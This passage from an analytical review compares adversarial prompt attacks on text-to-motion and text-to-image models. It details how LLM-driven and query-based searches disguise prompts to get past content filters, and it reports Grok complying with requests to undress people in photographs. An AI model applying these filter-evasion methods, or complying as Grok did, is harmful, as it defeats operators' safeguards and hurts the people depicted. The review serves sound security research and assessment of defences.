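The older evaluator ranked 19 of these 20 descriptions in the top half. Assuming both evaluators ranked the same clips, their results differ on at least seven of them. This difference is larger than any R-10 gap between the attacks on MLD, which is another reason to be cautious about small leads.

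RIATIG might also do better if it were adapted more carefully. Its motion prompts contain phrases such as "this image is from my recent visit" and "it s not just any movie", which suggest that it still drew its words from a source suited to pictures. The source of related words mattered a great deal in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a version that drew its words from motion descriptions would be a fairer comparison.

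### What each part of the search contributes

Miao and colleagues tested the parts of ALERT-Motion on MLD with the same 20 targets. They removed expansion, removed refinement, replaced the update step with a random one, and replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

| Version | R-1 | R-3 | FID | Multimodal distance | Perplexity | Adversarial similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
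| Full method with GPT-3.5 | 6 | 9 | 8.88 | 5.02 | 113 | 0.07 |
| Without expansion | 4 | 12 | 8.90 | 4.95 | 148 | 0.09 |
| Without refinement | 4 | 7 | 13.58 | 6.45 | 62 | 0.08 |
| Random update | 3 | 4 | 19.54 | 7.65 | 86 | 0.06 |
| Full method with Llama 3 8B | 5 | 7 | 6.88 | 5.23 | 781 | 0.04 |
| RIATIG | 4 | 11 | 10.90 | 5.37 | 1,102 | 0.13 |

They conclude that every step is crucial, but this is doubtful for expansion. Without it, R-1 falls from 6 to 4, R-3 rises from 9 to 12, and FID and multimodal distance barely change. The only clear drawback is a moderate increase in perplexity. Expansion runs once, before 50 iterations of rewriting, so the later steps may produce enough variety without it.

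The case for refinement is stronger, because all four measures of the motion get worse without it. The update step seems to matter most. With a random update, R-3 falls from 9 to 4 out of 20, close to the 3 expected from guessing, and multimodal distance is the worst in the table. The prompts remain fluent and far from the target text, so an LLM can easily write stealthy sentences without feedback, but few of them produce the chosen motion. This adds to the earlier evidence from R-1 that the scores guide the search. However, each version again has only 20 targets, and the drop from 9 to 4 is about as likely to be chance as the same gap at R-1 on MDM.

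Miao and colleagues also conclude that the method depends little on the LLM's performance, because the Llama version beat RIATIG in most columns. This seems right for the motions, where Llama has one fewer success than GPT-3.5 at R-1, two fewer at R-3, and a better FID. It doesn't hold for fluency, because perplexity rises from 113 with GPT-3.5 to 781 with Llama, which is about twice that of the plain descriptions and not far below RIATIG's 1,102.

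ALERT-Motion's clearest advantage is the fluency of its prompts, which depends on the LLM that writes them. An attacker today could use LLMs that write much better than either of these two, but there are no results for ALERT-Motion with a newer LLM.

### An attack or a loose paraphrase?

ALERT-Motion's sea-creature prompt for the swimmer ends with "as I glided through the aquarium". The speaker could be a visitor walking past the tanks, but swimming is also a reasonable interpretation and not a surprising one.

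RIATIG's prompt for the same target also refers to water, describing an image from "my recent visit at the Underwater Starborn". It never mentions anyone moving, so a swimming clip would be more surprising from this prompt than from the aquarium sentence. The macaronic prompt is a distorted copy of the target sentence, and a reader who knows some French or Spanish could probably work out much of it.

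Other published examples range from obvious paraphrases to much less expected matches:

- The target is a person jumping with raised hands and parted legs. ALERT-Motion's prompt has somebody who can't contain their excitement "as I bounce and bound". This is a description of jumping, although it leaves out the hands and legs.
- The target is a figure who seems to be fighting or dancing. The prompt is about two people "embracing each other with intense ardor" and enjoying their hobbies. It suggests energetic movement but doesn't specify either action.
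- The target is a person who slowly walks forward and comes back. The prompt advises the reader to "observe the movements and gestures of those around you" and to reflect on their own. Few people would expect that particular walk from this advice.
- The target is a person walking with outstretched arms as if balancing. The prompt describes spectators who are "entranced by the smooth and elegant motions" of animated characters. It has plenty of words about movement, but nothing about balance.

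The last two are the best examples of adversarial prompts in the sense used here. The attack's text similarity on MLD averages only 0.07, but the jumping prompt is closer to a paraphrase. An R-1 of 27 out of 100 may therefore include some ordinary paraphrases, though there is no count of them.

*You Think, You ACT* (2024) treats such indirect prompts as a legitimate use of motion models. For example, if a player shouts that a punch is coming from the left, the game character should dodge, even though the player never says "dodge". To train and test models on this task, the paper adds about 135,000 LLM-written "scene texts" to HumanML3D. They describe events or situations that fit the recorded motions, without naming the action.

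In one experiment, models trained only on ordinary action descriptions generated several motions for each scene text. A text counted as a hit if at least one motion was within a fixed distance of the recorded one. The hit rate was 64.4% for MDM and 61.8% for MLD, and rose to 73.4% and 72.4% after training on scene texts. These figures aren't comparable with R-1, because a hit takes only one success in several tries and depends on the threshold. But they suggest that MDM and MLD, the two models ALERT-Motion attacks, can often generate a fitting movement from a description of a situation without any attack.

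Several motions can fit the same scene text. Someone who sees a beautiful sunset might point at it or take a photograph, and the aquarium sentence could lead to swimming, strolling or looking at fish. If MLD generates a swimming motion for that sentence, the result is a reasonable interpretation. The attacker still gains something by finding wording that produces the desired motion, but this is a smaller failure of the model than generating swimming from advice about relationships.

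One way to separate the two cases would be to show people only the found prompt and ask them to pick the motion they'd expect from a list of 20. If they pick the target far more often than one time in 20, the prompt is a paraphrase. Miao and colleagues didn't run such a test.

The baseline of unrelated sentences suggested earlier would help assess prompts such as the advice about gestures, because MLD might produce a slow walk from many vague sentences. The random-update ablation comes closest to this baseline, and its low scores suggest that most target motions don't appear by default. But its results are only totals, so a few easy targets such as walking could account for its three successes at R-1.

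### Newer models and other teams

No one appears to have independently replicated ALERT-Motion or published a black-box attack that tries to make a newer text-to-motion model produce a chosen motion. Two months after the code's release, its ecosyste.ms listing showed 17 stars and no forks (copies that other developers make to work on the code), but that was too early to say much about later use. The survey *Multimodal Generative AI with Autoregressive LLMs for Human Motion Understanding and Generation* (2025) cites ALERT-Motion as a warning about malicious use but does not retest it.

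The closest later experiment involves MoMask and BAMM, which both represent motion as tokens. In *Human Motion Unlearning*, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite prompts that name a violent action, making them subtler without changing their meaning. In their examples, the new prompt describes a limb's movement without the forbidden word, and the unmodified MoMask still produces the action. This shows that an LLM can rewrite a prompt to get past a simple keyword filter.

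It doesn't show whether LLM-driven search beats rule-based search on MoMask, because GPT-4 received no scores from the motion model and there was no rule-based attack for comparison. The rewritten prompts are also paraphrases by design, so someone who reads the description of the limb's movement can picture roughly the motion the model generates. *SafeMo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with another newer model, DiP, but its main experiments use prompts from existing datasets, not from a search.

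Rule-based edits have worked on a wider range of motion models when the aim is only to degrade the output. In the synonym test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used a hand-built thesaurus to replace about a quarter of the words in each HumanML3D description at random, without any search. The altered descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals, yet MDM's FID rose from 0.544 to 6.283.

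Human raters also judged 200 motions per model. They rated 87.5% of MoMask's motions accurate with the original text and 49.5% with the synonyms. For T2M-GPT, the figures were 76.5% and 41.5%. Making these models fail therefore requires neither an LLM nor hundreds of queries. These results don't show whether ALERT-Motion or RIATIG works better, because both aim at a chosen motion, not just any failure.

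The order of events matters in video as it does in motion. *T2VAttack* (2025) presents two black-box attacks on text-to-video diffusion models, with separate objectives for a video's content and for how it changes over time. Video models output pixels instead of joint positions and learn from different data, so success against them would be weak evidence that the attacks would work on MDM or MoMask. Scoring time separately could still be useful for motion, because the LLM can't use a single TMR similarity to distinguish a clip with the wrong poses from one with the right poses in the wrong order.

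## Does the same comparison hold for text-to-image models?

An LLM makes adversarial prompts read much more naturally on image models, as it does on motion models. It is less clear that it also makes attacks succeed more often, since results vary with the filter and with who ran the test. The evidence is also less direct, because most image attacks try to get any picture of a forbidden kind past a filter, whereas ALERT-Motion and RIATIG aim for a chosen output.

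### What proposes the next prompt

SneakyPrompt is the most similar to RIATIG's fixed edits, because a program substitutes tokens in an existing prompt. It chooses the substitutions by reinforcement learning, using two signals: whether the victim model returned an image, and how similar that image is to the intended one. A blocked prompt provides only the first signal, because there is no image to compare.

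In other attacks, an LLM writes the candidates. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced JailFuzzer, in which language models revise a prompt after each failure. They can use a block as a signal to try something else, but the block doesn't identify what was wrong. DACA, from *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, also has an LLM rewrite the request, but it doesn't use the victim's replies to improve the prompt. MDEA combines an LLM with genetic search. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe it in one sentence in *CAHS-Attack* but don't test it.

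DiffZOO and PLA estimate gradients from queries. The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient, but can shift the numbers $\psi$ that determine the prompt slightly in two opposite directions and compare the results:

$$\hat g(\psi) = \frac{L(\psi + c\Delta) - L(\psi - c\Delta)}{2c\Delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a random direction, $c$ is a small step, and $L$ is the loss, which is lower when the picture is closer to the target. If the loss is 0.6 on one side and 0.5 on the other, the search moves towards the second. If a filter blocks both prompts, the attacker gets two identical black images, so the losses are equal and the estimate is zero. *PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this mainly by continuing in the direction of the previous step. Going back to the ordinary estimate reduced success on one set of prompts from 95% to 58%, so blocked queries are a serious obstacle for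 this kind of search.

### A chosen image with filters in the way

*UPAM* (Peng, Ke and Liu, 2024) combines an LLM with estimated gradients. It is the closest image counterpart to ALERT-Motion because it targets a particular picture. It leaves the weights of LLaMA, an open LLM from Meta, unchanged and trains only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, whose weights are the $\psi$ in the formula. The adapted model rewrites a plain caption into an adversarial prompt.

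Training starts with the problem of blocked prompts. UPAM samples ten settings of the adapter at distance $r$ from the current one, writes a prompt with each, and records only whether the victim returned a picture. In the later version, *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, the direction of the next step is

$$g_{\text{pass}}(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi(\psi + r z_n)\, z_n ,$$

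where $z_n$ is a random direction of length one, and $\Phi$ is 1 if a picture came back and 0 if not. If three of the ten settings return pictures, the adapter moves in the average direction of those three. If none does, UPAM increases $r$ and samples again. The 2024 version moved away from the blocked settings instead, and the two rules give almost the same results.

Once the model reliably returns pictures, UPAM moves back towards the boundary between blocked and accepted prompts. An accepted prompt far from that boundary is likely to be about something else, so it would not produce the target. A second stage then uses the two-sided estimate to make the pictures more like the target, and removes the part of each step that points towards the boundary. R-1 falls from 38.6% to 0.2% without the first stage, and to 23.3% without the second.

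The results below come from a test in which Peng and colleagues treated ten harmless subjects, including boats, kites and pizza, as forbidden. The 2025 paper also tested prompts for harmful content, and UPAM again had the highest R-1. The attacked models were released stand-ins for DALL·E, DALL·E 2 and Imagen, each protected by a word list and an image checker.

| Attack | R-1 on the three victims | Perplexity | Average queries |
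|---|---|---|---|
| UPAM | 37–41% | 504–718 | 168–173 in training, then 1 |
| UPAM, trained first on open models | 20–25% | 529–758 | 10 in training, then 1 |
| SneakyPrompt | 12–15% | 1,028–1,457 | 344–453 |
| RIATIG | 8–9% | 993–1,076 | 354–387 |

The filters partly explain why RIATIG did so much worse here than in its original tests. It computes its fitness score from the generated image, so it can't score a blocked prompt. Peng and colleagues also counted any search that took more than ten minutes as a failure, and RIATIG's searches averaged six to seven minutes. UPAM still led when attacking ten given targets without prior training. It reached R-1 on about seven of them with 66 to 72 queries each, while SneakyPrompt reached it on three or four and RIATIG on fewer than one.

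One ablation suggests that the LLM isn't responsible for UPAM's lead. When Peng and colleagues replaced LLaMA with an untrained network of the same design, R-1 barely changed, from 38.56% to 38.45%, but perplexity rose from 641 to 3,955. These figures suggest that the attack succeeds because of the estimated gradients, while the LLM makes the prompts more fluent. In ALERT-Motion, the smaller Llama model similarly hit nearly as many targets with much less fluent prompts.

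The success figure is hard to explain, though, because an untrained network starts out producing random tokens and would have to learn to write prompts that work as well as LLaMA's. The perplexity without LLaMA is also the same in the 2024 and 2025 papers (3,954.85), although the success rate differs slightly. Peng and colleagues may have reused the number, so the ablation is weaker evidence for the conclusion than a new test would be.

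As with ALERT-Motion, it is unclear whether UPAM's prompts are attacks or paraphrases. For a caption about wooden boats docked on a beach, UPAM produced a prompt about "a collection of timbered watercraft" secured at the seafront. A reader would expect boats from this description, even though UPAM's average text similarity to the target prompt is only 0.14 to 0.18. A wordy paraphrase can get past a list of blocked words without showing that the image model misunderstands anything.

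### What access to the text encoder adds

A black-box search can find prompts that produce a chosen kind of picture without using an LLM. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Chao and colleagues (2023) found prompts that made image models produce a chosen class, even when the search excluded tokens related to that class. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) gave the attacker more access and reported a much higher success rate than RIATIG's.

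Zhang and colleagues start from an unrelated sentence and try to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw, for example, a toucan, a pizza or a tractor. They either replace the words that aren't nouns or add five words at the end. They exclude the ten words closest to the target. They call the setting grey-box because the attacker can compute gradients in the text encoder but treats the rest of the model as a black box.

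The attack first generates ten reference pictures of the target and then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{u=1}^{10}\big(1 - \cos(f_u, f_p)\big),$$

where $f_u$ is the CLIP embedding of a reference picture and $f_p$ is that of the prompt. To get around the gaps between words, the search keeps a movable vector for each position in the prompt. At every step it replaces each vector with the nearest permitted token, runs the encoder on those real tokens, and applies the resulting gradient to the movable vectors. After enough small moves, a vector is closer to a different token and the prompt changes. The attack therefore needs pictures of the target at the start, but no feedback from the victim during the search.

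Zhang and colleagues paired 100 sentences with ten targets and generated ten pictures for each pair. With word replacement, 44.8% of their prompts produced the target at least once, compared with 4.6% for RIATIG. With added words, the figures were 35.1% and 2.9%. Of the individual pictures, 25.7% showed the target with word replacement, compared with 1.3% for RIATIG.

This is strong evidence that RIATIG works poorly on Stable Diffusion 2.1 under these rules, but it isn't evidence for or against LLMs, because neither attack uses one to write prompts and RIATIG lacked the gradients. The size of the gap also depends on the task. When the aim was to produce a style such as watercolour or animation while keeping the original subject, word replacement succeeded for 29.8% of the new attack's prompts and 24.5% of RIATIG's. The unaltered sentences already produced the target style 17.5% of the time.

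Much of the attack consists of finding hints that the list of banned words missed. Successful prompts used "spitfire" for a warplane, "deere" (a tractor maker) for a tractor, and "pollo", Spanish for chicken, for a cockerel. One pizza prompt reads "A cannon rests stoically pepperoni the historic battleground". Prompts that CLIP classified as being about the target succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with an average of 21.8% for all prompts with added words. People can recognise many of these hints too, so a low score from a keyword detector overstates how well the prompts hide their target.

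### A mismatch between prompt and picture

CAHS-Attack, by Xia and colleagues, is designed only to make the picture differ from the prompt. Like the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues, it searches for the text whose CLIP embedding is least similar to the original prompt's. The search needs no pictures, but it does need the victim model's text encoder, even though Xia and colleagues call the attack black-box.

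A genetic algorithm first changes three characters in the prompt. It has no crossover, and each mutation either picks a new character for an altered position or restores that position and alters another. The best results become starting points for a Monte Carlo tree search, which adds three characters to the end of the prompt. Each branch of the tree is a partial ending. The search extends a promising branch by one character, fills in the rest at random several times, and scores the complete prompts. It uses the scores to choose which branch to explore next. It also keeps the best ending found so far, so that a good ending isn't lost when the others on its branch score poorly and lower the average.

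On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for short prompts fell from 0.279 to 0.149, while the older genetic attack by Zhuang and colleagues lowered it only to 0.257. On long prompts, the score fell from 0.318 to 0.253, and the genetic attack had no effect. The tests used 50,000 pictures per condition, so chance can't explain these differences.

The short prompts were easy to attack, however, because they all had the form "A photo of" followed by the name of an object, and changing three characters can destroy the only informative word. The genetic step alone lowered the score to 0.163. With a fixed ending such as "###" in place of the tree search, the score was 0.160, so most of the damage came from the edits inside the prompt. CAHS-Attack is good evidence that fixed edits can spoil a picture with little computation, as they do for motion.

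### JailFuzzer against SneakyPrompt

The main comparison between an LLM-driven attack and token substitution on image models concerns filters. Most teams in this area test their own new attack and find that it does best. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also introduces an attack, but it includes tests of three attacks developed by other teams, JailFuzzer, SneakyPrompt and DACA, under the same filters.

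The tests used three sets of risky prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers added one filter at a time to the model's built-in checker. On DALL·E 3, the attacks had to pass whatever filters OpenAI had in place. An attack counted only if it passed every filter and a separate classifier judged the picture unsafe. The percentages below are simple averages of the published results for new searches on the three prompt sets. The last column also counts the tests in which Wen and colleagues reused successful prompts.

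| Victim and added filter | JailFuzzer | SneakyPrompt | DACA | SneakyPrompt ahead of JailFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, text and image together | 37% | 44% | 30% | 5 of 6 measures |
| SD 1.4, word list | 55% | 58% | 17% | 4 of 6 |
| SD 1.4, text classifier | 74% | 69% | 20% | 1 of 6 |
| SD 1.4, image classifier | 74% | 91% | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| SD 1.4, CLIP-based image classifier | 75% | 73% | 24% | 0 of 6 |
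| DALL·E 3, own filters | 15% | 23% | 15% | 5 of 6 |

SneakyPrompt leads on 21 of the 36 measures and JailFuzzer on 15, so neither is clearly better. DACA does far worse than both on Stable Diffusion. Using an LLM that doesn't learn from the victim model's responses therefore helps little here, as in the ALERT-Motion ablation with random updates.

CRACK, the new attack from Wen and colleagues, is also LLM-driven and has the highest success rate for new searches in every row, between 79% and 96% on Stable Diffusion and 44% on DALL·E 3. Three LLM agents propose, criticise and score each revision, and reinforcement learning chooses the type of rewrite. This suggests that an LLM with better feedback can beat token substitution, but some of the numbers are odd. In one ablation, under the joint text-and-image filter, the proposing agent alone succeeded on 55% to 60% of prompts, while the full system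 minus the criticising agent succeeded on only 30% to 44%. It is hard to see why adding the scoring agent and the learned choice of rewrites would make the attack worse. The paper's text also gives 66.35% for a result that its table lists as 76.35%.

Dong and colleagues report much better results for JailFuzzer. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, it had the highest success rate for new searches under every filter, usually 100%, and it needed fewer queries than SneakyPrompt under most filters. In a harmless test with a filter that blocks pictures of dogs and cats, JailFuzzer got past the filter for 94% to 97% of the prompts, averaging six to ten queries.

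The largest disagreement is over DALL·E 3, where Dong and colleagues report that JailFuzzer succeeded on 82% of prompts, while Wen and colleagues report 12% to 17%. Dong and colleagues' definition of success probably explains much of the gap. They required that a prompt pass the filter and that the picture reach a certain CLIP similarity to the target prompt, but not that a classifier find the picture unsafe. Their FID results suggest that many of the pictures were off target. The DALL·E 3 pictures had an FID of 309 from real pictures of the forbidden kind, slightly more than the 299 for unrelated pictures from Stable Diffusion. Dong and colleagues attribute the high value to DALL·E 3's distinctive style, which may be part of the reason.

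Attacks on text-to-image models show a fluency gap like the one between ALERT-Motion and RIATIG. In tests by Dong and colleagues, average perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was between 28 and 39 for JailFuzzer, between 38 and 80 for DACA, and between 338 and 1,147 for SneakyPrompt.

### Why the ranking changes

An attacker's LLM may refuse to help, unlike a program that swaps tokens, and this limits the choice of LLM. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 and left out GPT-4 and Qwen 3 because those models' safety mechanisms restrict how they handle sensitive content. Dong and colleagues built JailFuzzer on the open models LLaVA and Vicuna. An attacker who wants forbidden images may therefore be unable to use the most capable LLMs, though this limit doesn't apply when the target image is harmless.

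Refusal doesn't explain the table by itself. A reluctant LLM should hurt JailFuzzer under every filter, yet JailFuzzer loses on all six measures under one image classifier and wins on all six under the other. Refusal would fit the differences between prompt sets, though. In new searches, JailFuzzer loses to SneakyPrompt in five of six settings on the only set made up entirely of sexual content, but wins in seven of twelve on the other two sets. The LLM may be refusing or toning down the most explicit requests, but Wen and colleagues also used a different classifier to judge the sexual-content set. Counting refusals for each prompt set would help separate these explanations.

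Differences between filters fit the results better, since the ranking changes when only the filter changes. Wen and colleagues suggest that SneakyPrompt's token changes are especially effective against classifiers that check only the image, but JailFuzzer does slightly better against the CLIP-based classifier, which also checks only the image. They also argue that SneakyPrompt's advantage doesn't carry over to filters that check text and image together, but in their table it beats JailFuzzer on five of six measures under that type of filter. It is still unclear why the filter affects the ranking.

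Adding filters also makes undirected rewriting much less useful. Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write 10,000 random paraphrases. With only a text filter, 12.3% passed and still matched the intended content. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a third filter that compares text and image reduced it to 0.4%. At 0.4%, 40 independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of at least one success. Results against a single filter can therefore overstate how well an LLM without feedback would do against several.

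Query budgets are the hardest factor to separate because they aren't counted the same way for every attack. Wen and colleagues report that SneakyPrompt needs up to about 40 queries on Stable Diffusion, JailFuzzer about 30 and CRACK only six. But the six for CRACK are calls to helper models, one to the criticising agent and one to the scoring agent in each of three rounds, not queries to the victim model. The comparison may therefore make CRACK look more efficient than it is.

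*DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of what extra attempts can do. Dang and colleagues attacked six versions of Stable Diffusion that developers had modified to suppress certain content. On one set of prompts, DiffZOO succeeded 58% of the time on average, SneakyPrompt 17%, and the unaltered prompts 21%. They then replaced DiffZOO's estimated gradients with random synonym swaps and allowed the same number of candidate prompts. The random version succeeded 50% of the time, achieving about three quarters of DiffZOO's gain over the unaltered prompts. On a second set of prompts, the random version succeeded 80% of the time and DiffZOO 93%.

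Even this comparison favours DiffZOO, because it matches the number of candidates but does not count the queries used to estimate gradients. Based on the published settings, a full run tries 48 candidates and uses at least 1,920 more queries to estimate gradients. DiffZOO took 40 hours on average, and the random version took two.

Attacks that use more queries don't always succeed more often. RIATIG used about twice as many as UPAM on the harmless targets and succeeded far less often. But the DiffZOO control shows that a new attack can easily beat SneakyPrompt without a better search. Wen and colleagues varied the LLM, the filter and the number of rounds for CRACK, but none of these studies varies all three factors in a comparison of JailFuzzer with SneakyPrompt, so it remains unclear how much each factor contributes to the mixed ranking.

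### Commercial image models

Much of the evidence comes from open models. UPAM attacked stand-ins for commercial systems, and the "online services" in the DiffZOO tests were older open-source versions. Those tests used 20 prompts per condition, and random synonym swaps beat DiffZOO in three of four cases.

DALL·E 3 is the commercial model with the most comparable results, and its filters were clearly harder to pass than those added to Stable Diffusion. Lyu and colleagues tested it with 20 prompts in each of two categories, generated four pictures per prompt, and had six people judge them. The better of PLA's two versions succeeded 45% of the time in one category and 52% in the other, compared with 7% and 13% for SneakyPrompt. In the 2026 tests by Wen and colleagues, new SneakyPrompt searches succeeded 21% to 26% of the time, so even the baseline's success rate varies a good deal between teams.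 Lyu and colleagues didn't test an LLM-driven attack such as JailFuzzer, and Wen and colleagues didn't test PLA, so the two studies don't show which kind of search works best on DALL·E 3.

DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, so these percentages may not hold for the image generators available in late 2026, which may have different text encoders and filters. A search that depends on CLIP's odd associations could lose its advantage on a model with a different text encoder, while an LLM that writes readable paraphrases might not.

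## What harm could such an attack do, and to whom?

An adversarial prompt is usually a slow way to get a particular motion. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, the attacker already has the target motion as a file and could use that. The attacker could also type a plain description of the motion, which worked better than ALERT-Motion's prompts in the larger test. The attack is useful only if something blocks these more direct methods.

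### Who would need a disguised prompt?

Suppose players in an online game can type a description and have their characters perform it in front of others, and the game rejects any prompt that mentions an obscene gesture. A player who finds an innocent-looking sentence that produces the gesture can still make their character perform it. The other players are the main victims, but the studio may also be responsible. Under Uthana's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, a studio that builds the company's text-to-motion service into a game is responsible for what its players do with the service.

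The attacker might also have to get somebody else to enter the prompt, perhaps by posting it in a list of useful animation prompts. An animator who copies it will probably notice the problem and lose a minute or so, since Unity's guide to its text-to-motion tool, *Create an animation clip*, explains that users can play each clip by hovering over it. The attack is more worrying if nobody looks at the motion before a character or a robot performs it.

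A harmless-looking prompt also gives the user an excuse. If the log contains only a sentence about an aquarium, the user can plausibly blame the model, because these models do make mistakes.

Most people who want a harmful animation have easier options. An attacker who already has the target motion can upload it as an animation file to the plugin in Snap's *Character Animation*, which accepts files as well as text prompts. Unity's tool can copy a movement from a video. Anyone with suitable hardware can download Tencent's *HY-Motion 1.0*, a billion-parameter text-to-motion model, and run it with no operator to filter the prompts. Its licence allows free commercial use by companies with up to 100 million monthly users, according to This Is Game SEA's *Tencent Unveils HY-Motion 1.0, An Open Source AI Model*.

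Searching for an adversarial prompt on a commercial service takes time and money. Uthana advertises clips in as little as three seconds, so the 500 to 1,000 queries estimated earlier for ALERT-Motion would take at least 25 to 50 minutes if the attacker sent them one after another. Uthana also charges for every completed clip, even if the customer dislikes the result.

The harm from a motion depends on how the attacker uses it. Text-to-motion models produce a moving skeleton, without a face, clothes or surroundings. De Matteis and colleagues classify 7.7% of the motions in HumanML3D as toxic and worry about violent virtual simulations, but a punch is also an ordinary part of a boxing game. Miao and colleagues also warn of explicit violent content, but the two works they cite for this are about image data and image generation. Offensive gestures are a clearer case, because a Nazi salute is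 recognisable even on a bare skeleton.

### Do any motion services filter prompts?

None of the text-to-motion services discussed here clearly documents a filter on its motion prompts. Unity comes closest. According to its content policy (Unity, 2024; last updated in June 2026), an automated system scans prompts and outputs in its AI tools and blocks harassment, sexually explicit content and attempts to manipulate the AI into ignoring its safety controls. The policy doesn't specify whether this covers the animation generator, and Unity's instructions for generating motions don't mention a filter.

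Unity prohibits violent content, but violence is not among the categories the system currently blocks. Someone who wants a clip of a punch would therefore have no reason to disguise the request. A sexual motion is a more plausible target for an attack. The system analyses text and images, so if it scans animation prompts but not the resulting joint positions, a disguised prompt could get through.

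Other services rely on rules for users. Snap's *Generative Lens Tools Terms* (2024) require prompts and outputs to be suitable for people aged 13 and over, and make users responsible for both. Uthana prohibits unlawful use and attempts to get around access restrictions, but doesn't list violent or sexual motions among its restrictions. Under such rules, a prohibited output is still prohibited when the prompt is disguised, though the violation might be harder to notice.

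Some image and video services do screen prompts. Luma AI's *Content Policy*, for example, states that automated systems screen all text prompts before processing them. An attack on such a service would have a filter to bypass.

Kinetix lets players turn videos into character animations. Its *UGC Moderation* describes a model that checks the movement itself, detecting and correcting basic offensive moves such as the Nazi salute and the middle finger. AWS, whose cloud services Kinetix uses, describes an additional check of the uploaded video and a second screening before players can share the result. Kinetix starts from video, so these checks are not evidence about prompt attacks. But a text-to-motion service could check its output similarly, and innocent wording alone would not get an offensive gesture past that check.

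### The claim that existing filters fail

In the discussion section of their August 2024 preprint, Miao and colleagues say they have demonstrated that their attack gets past existing content filters applied directly to a motion model. But they report no experiments that use a filter. They assume that a prompt evades detection if it stays within their limit on text similarity.

Most of the published targets are unsuitable for testing a content filter. There is no reason for a content filter to block "a person swam in free style", so getting the sea-creature prompt past one would not show that the attack can evade filters. A proper test would start with descriptions that a particular filter blocks, then count how many adversarial prompts pass that filter and still produce the blocked motion.

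The claim could still be partly true, because ALERT-Motion's prompts are fluent and rarely name the target action, so a list of forbidden words would probably miss many of them. But the search might not succeed with the filter in place, because ALERT-Motion can't score a blocked prompt. RIATIG has the same limitation and did poorly on filtered image models. An attacker with an unfiltered copy of the model could search on that instead, but the copy would also accept a plain description of the action.

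### How people have misused image generators

People have misused image generators on a large scale without searching for adversarial prompts. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. Some of the photographs showed minors. The users mostly typed plain requests, many in public replies. Grok was editing existing photographs rather than generating pictures from text alone, but the weakness was that it accepted requests it should have refused.

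In a case that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services. It also alleged that the group altered how the services worked and resold access, along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The group was trying to defeat safeguards, so prompt wording may have played a part, but the scheme depended on stolen access. Neither case appears to have involved an automated search like those described here.

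A user can also run an open-weight image model such as Stable Diffusion locally, switch off its safety checker and type a plain request. The victims are often people whose photographs or names are used without their consent, and they suffer the same harm whether the prompt was plain or disguised.

Two cases can't rule out the use of automated search. Public reports probably miss some attacks, because successful disguised prompts are designed to be hard to spot. Search also becomes more attractive to attackers when a commercial model is much better than the open ones and its filters reliably block plain requests. The tests on DALL·E 3 suggest that such attacks can work on a filtered commercial model, so the risk is more immediate for image services than for motion services. But a developer whose model accepts plain harmful requests should fix that first.

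### From a sentence to a moving robot

Miao and colleagues also warn that generated motions could make robots endanger people. In 2024 they described controlling robots with generated motions as a future use, and the controller they cited was for simulated characters. Researchers have since run generated motions on physical robots, including NAO (*Realizing Text-Driven Motion Generation on NAO Robot*, 2025) and the Unitree G1 humanoid (*PhysMoDPO*, 2026).

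*Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026) describes how a text prompt becomes movement on a G1 robot. A text-to-motion model first generates several human motions from the prompt. Software then converts each motion to the G1's joints, a step called retargeting, because a robot's proportions and range of movement differ from a person's. A tracking controller tries to follow each converted motion in a physics simulation while keeping the robot balanced. The system selects the motion that the controller followed best and runs it on the real robot. All 177 motions selected this way finished with the robot still standing.

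These steps could disrupt an attack. Retargeting changes the movement, so a prompt optimised for a human skeleton may match its target less well on the robot. Selection favours motions that the controller can follow, which may not be the ones closest to the attacker's target. Memmesheimer and Behnke found that selection couldn't fix failures on prompts that require the robot to lower its pelvis, so motions such as lying down would be difficult targets. ALERT-Motion's experiments use only the human skeleton, so they don't show how many of its prompts would still work after these steps.

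Staying upright is not the same as being safe, however. A robot can throw a punch with perfect balance, and a controller that follows the punch accurately has done its job. A developer could try to stop a dangerous movement at several points:

| Stage | Possible check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reject dangerous requests | A dangerous motion from a harmless-looking prompt |
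| Generated motion | Reject or correct known unsafe movements | An ordinary movement that is dangerous near a person |
| Simulation | Reject falls and motions the controller can't follow | A well-balanced punch |
| Physical robot | Keep its arms away from people, or cut the power | An offensive gesture made at a distance |

*SafeFlow* (2026) has a gate for physically infeasible motions and for prompts unlike its training data. *CSF* (2026) introduces a safety filter for motion generators and cites adversarial text-to-motion attacks as a reason to check the generated motion as well as the prompt. It also accounts for the people and objects that the robot perceives.

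The same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring boiling water, where the arm moves the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A model such as MDM receives only text and has no information about who is nearby. An undisguised prompt such as "Swing your right arm" could therefore injure someone, and a prompt filter would have little reason to block it. Barez argues for protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These would also limit the damage from an adversarial prompt, because they don't depend on its wording.

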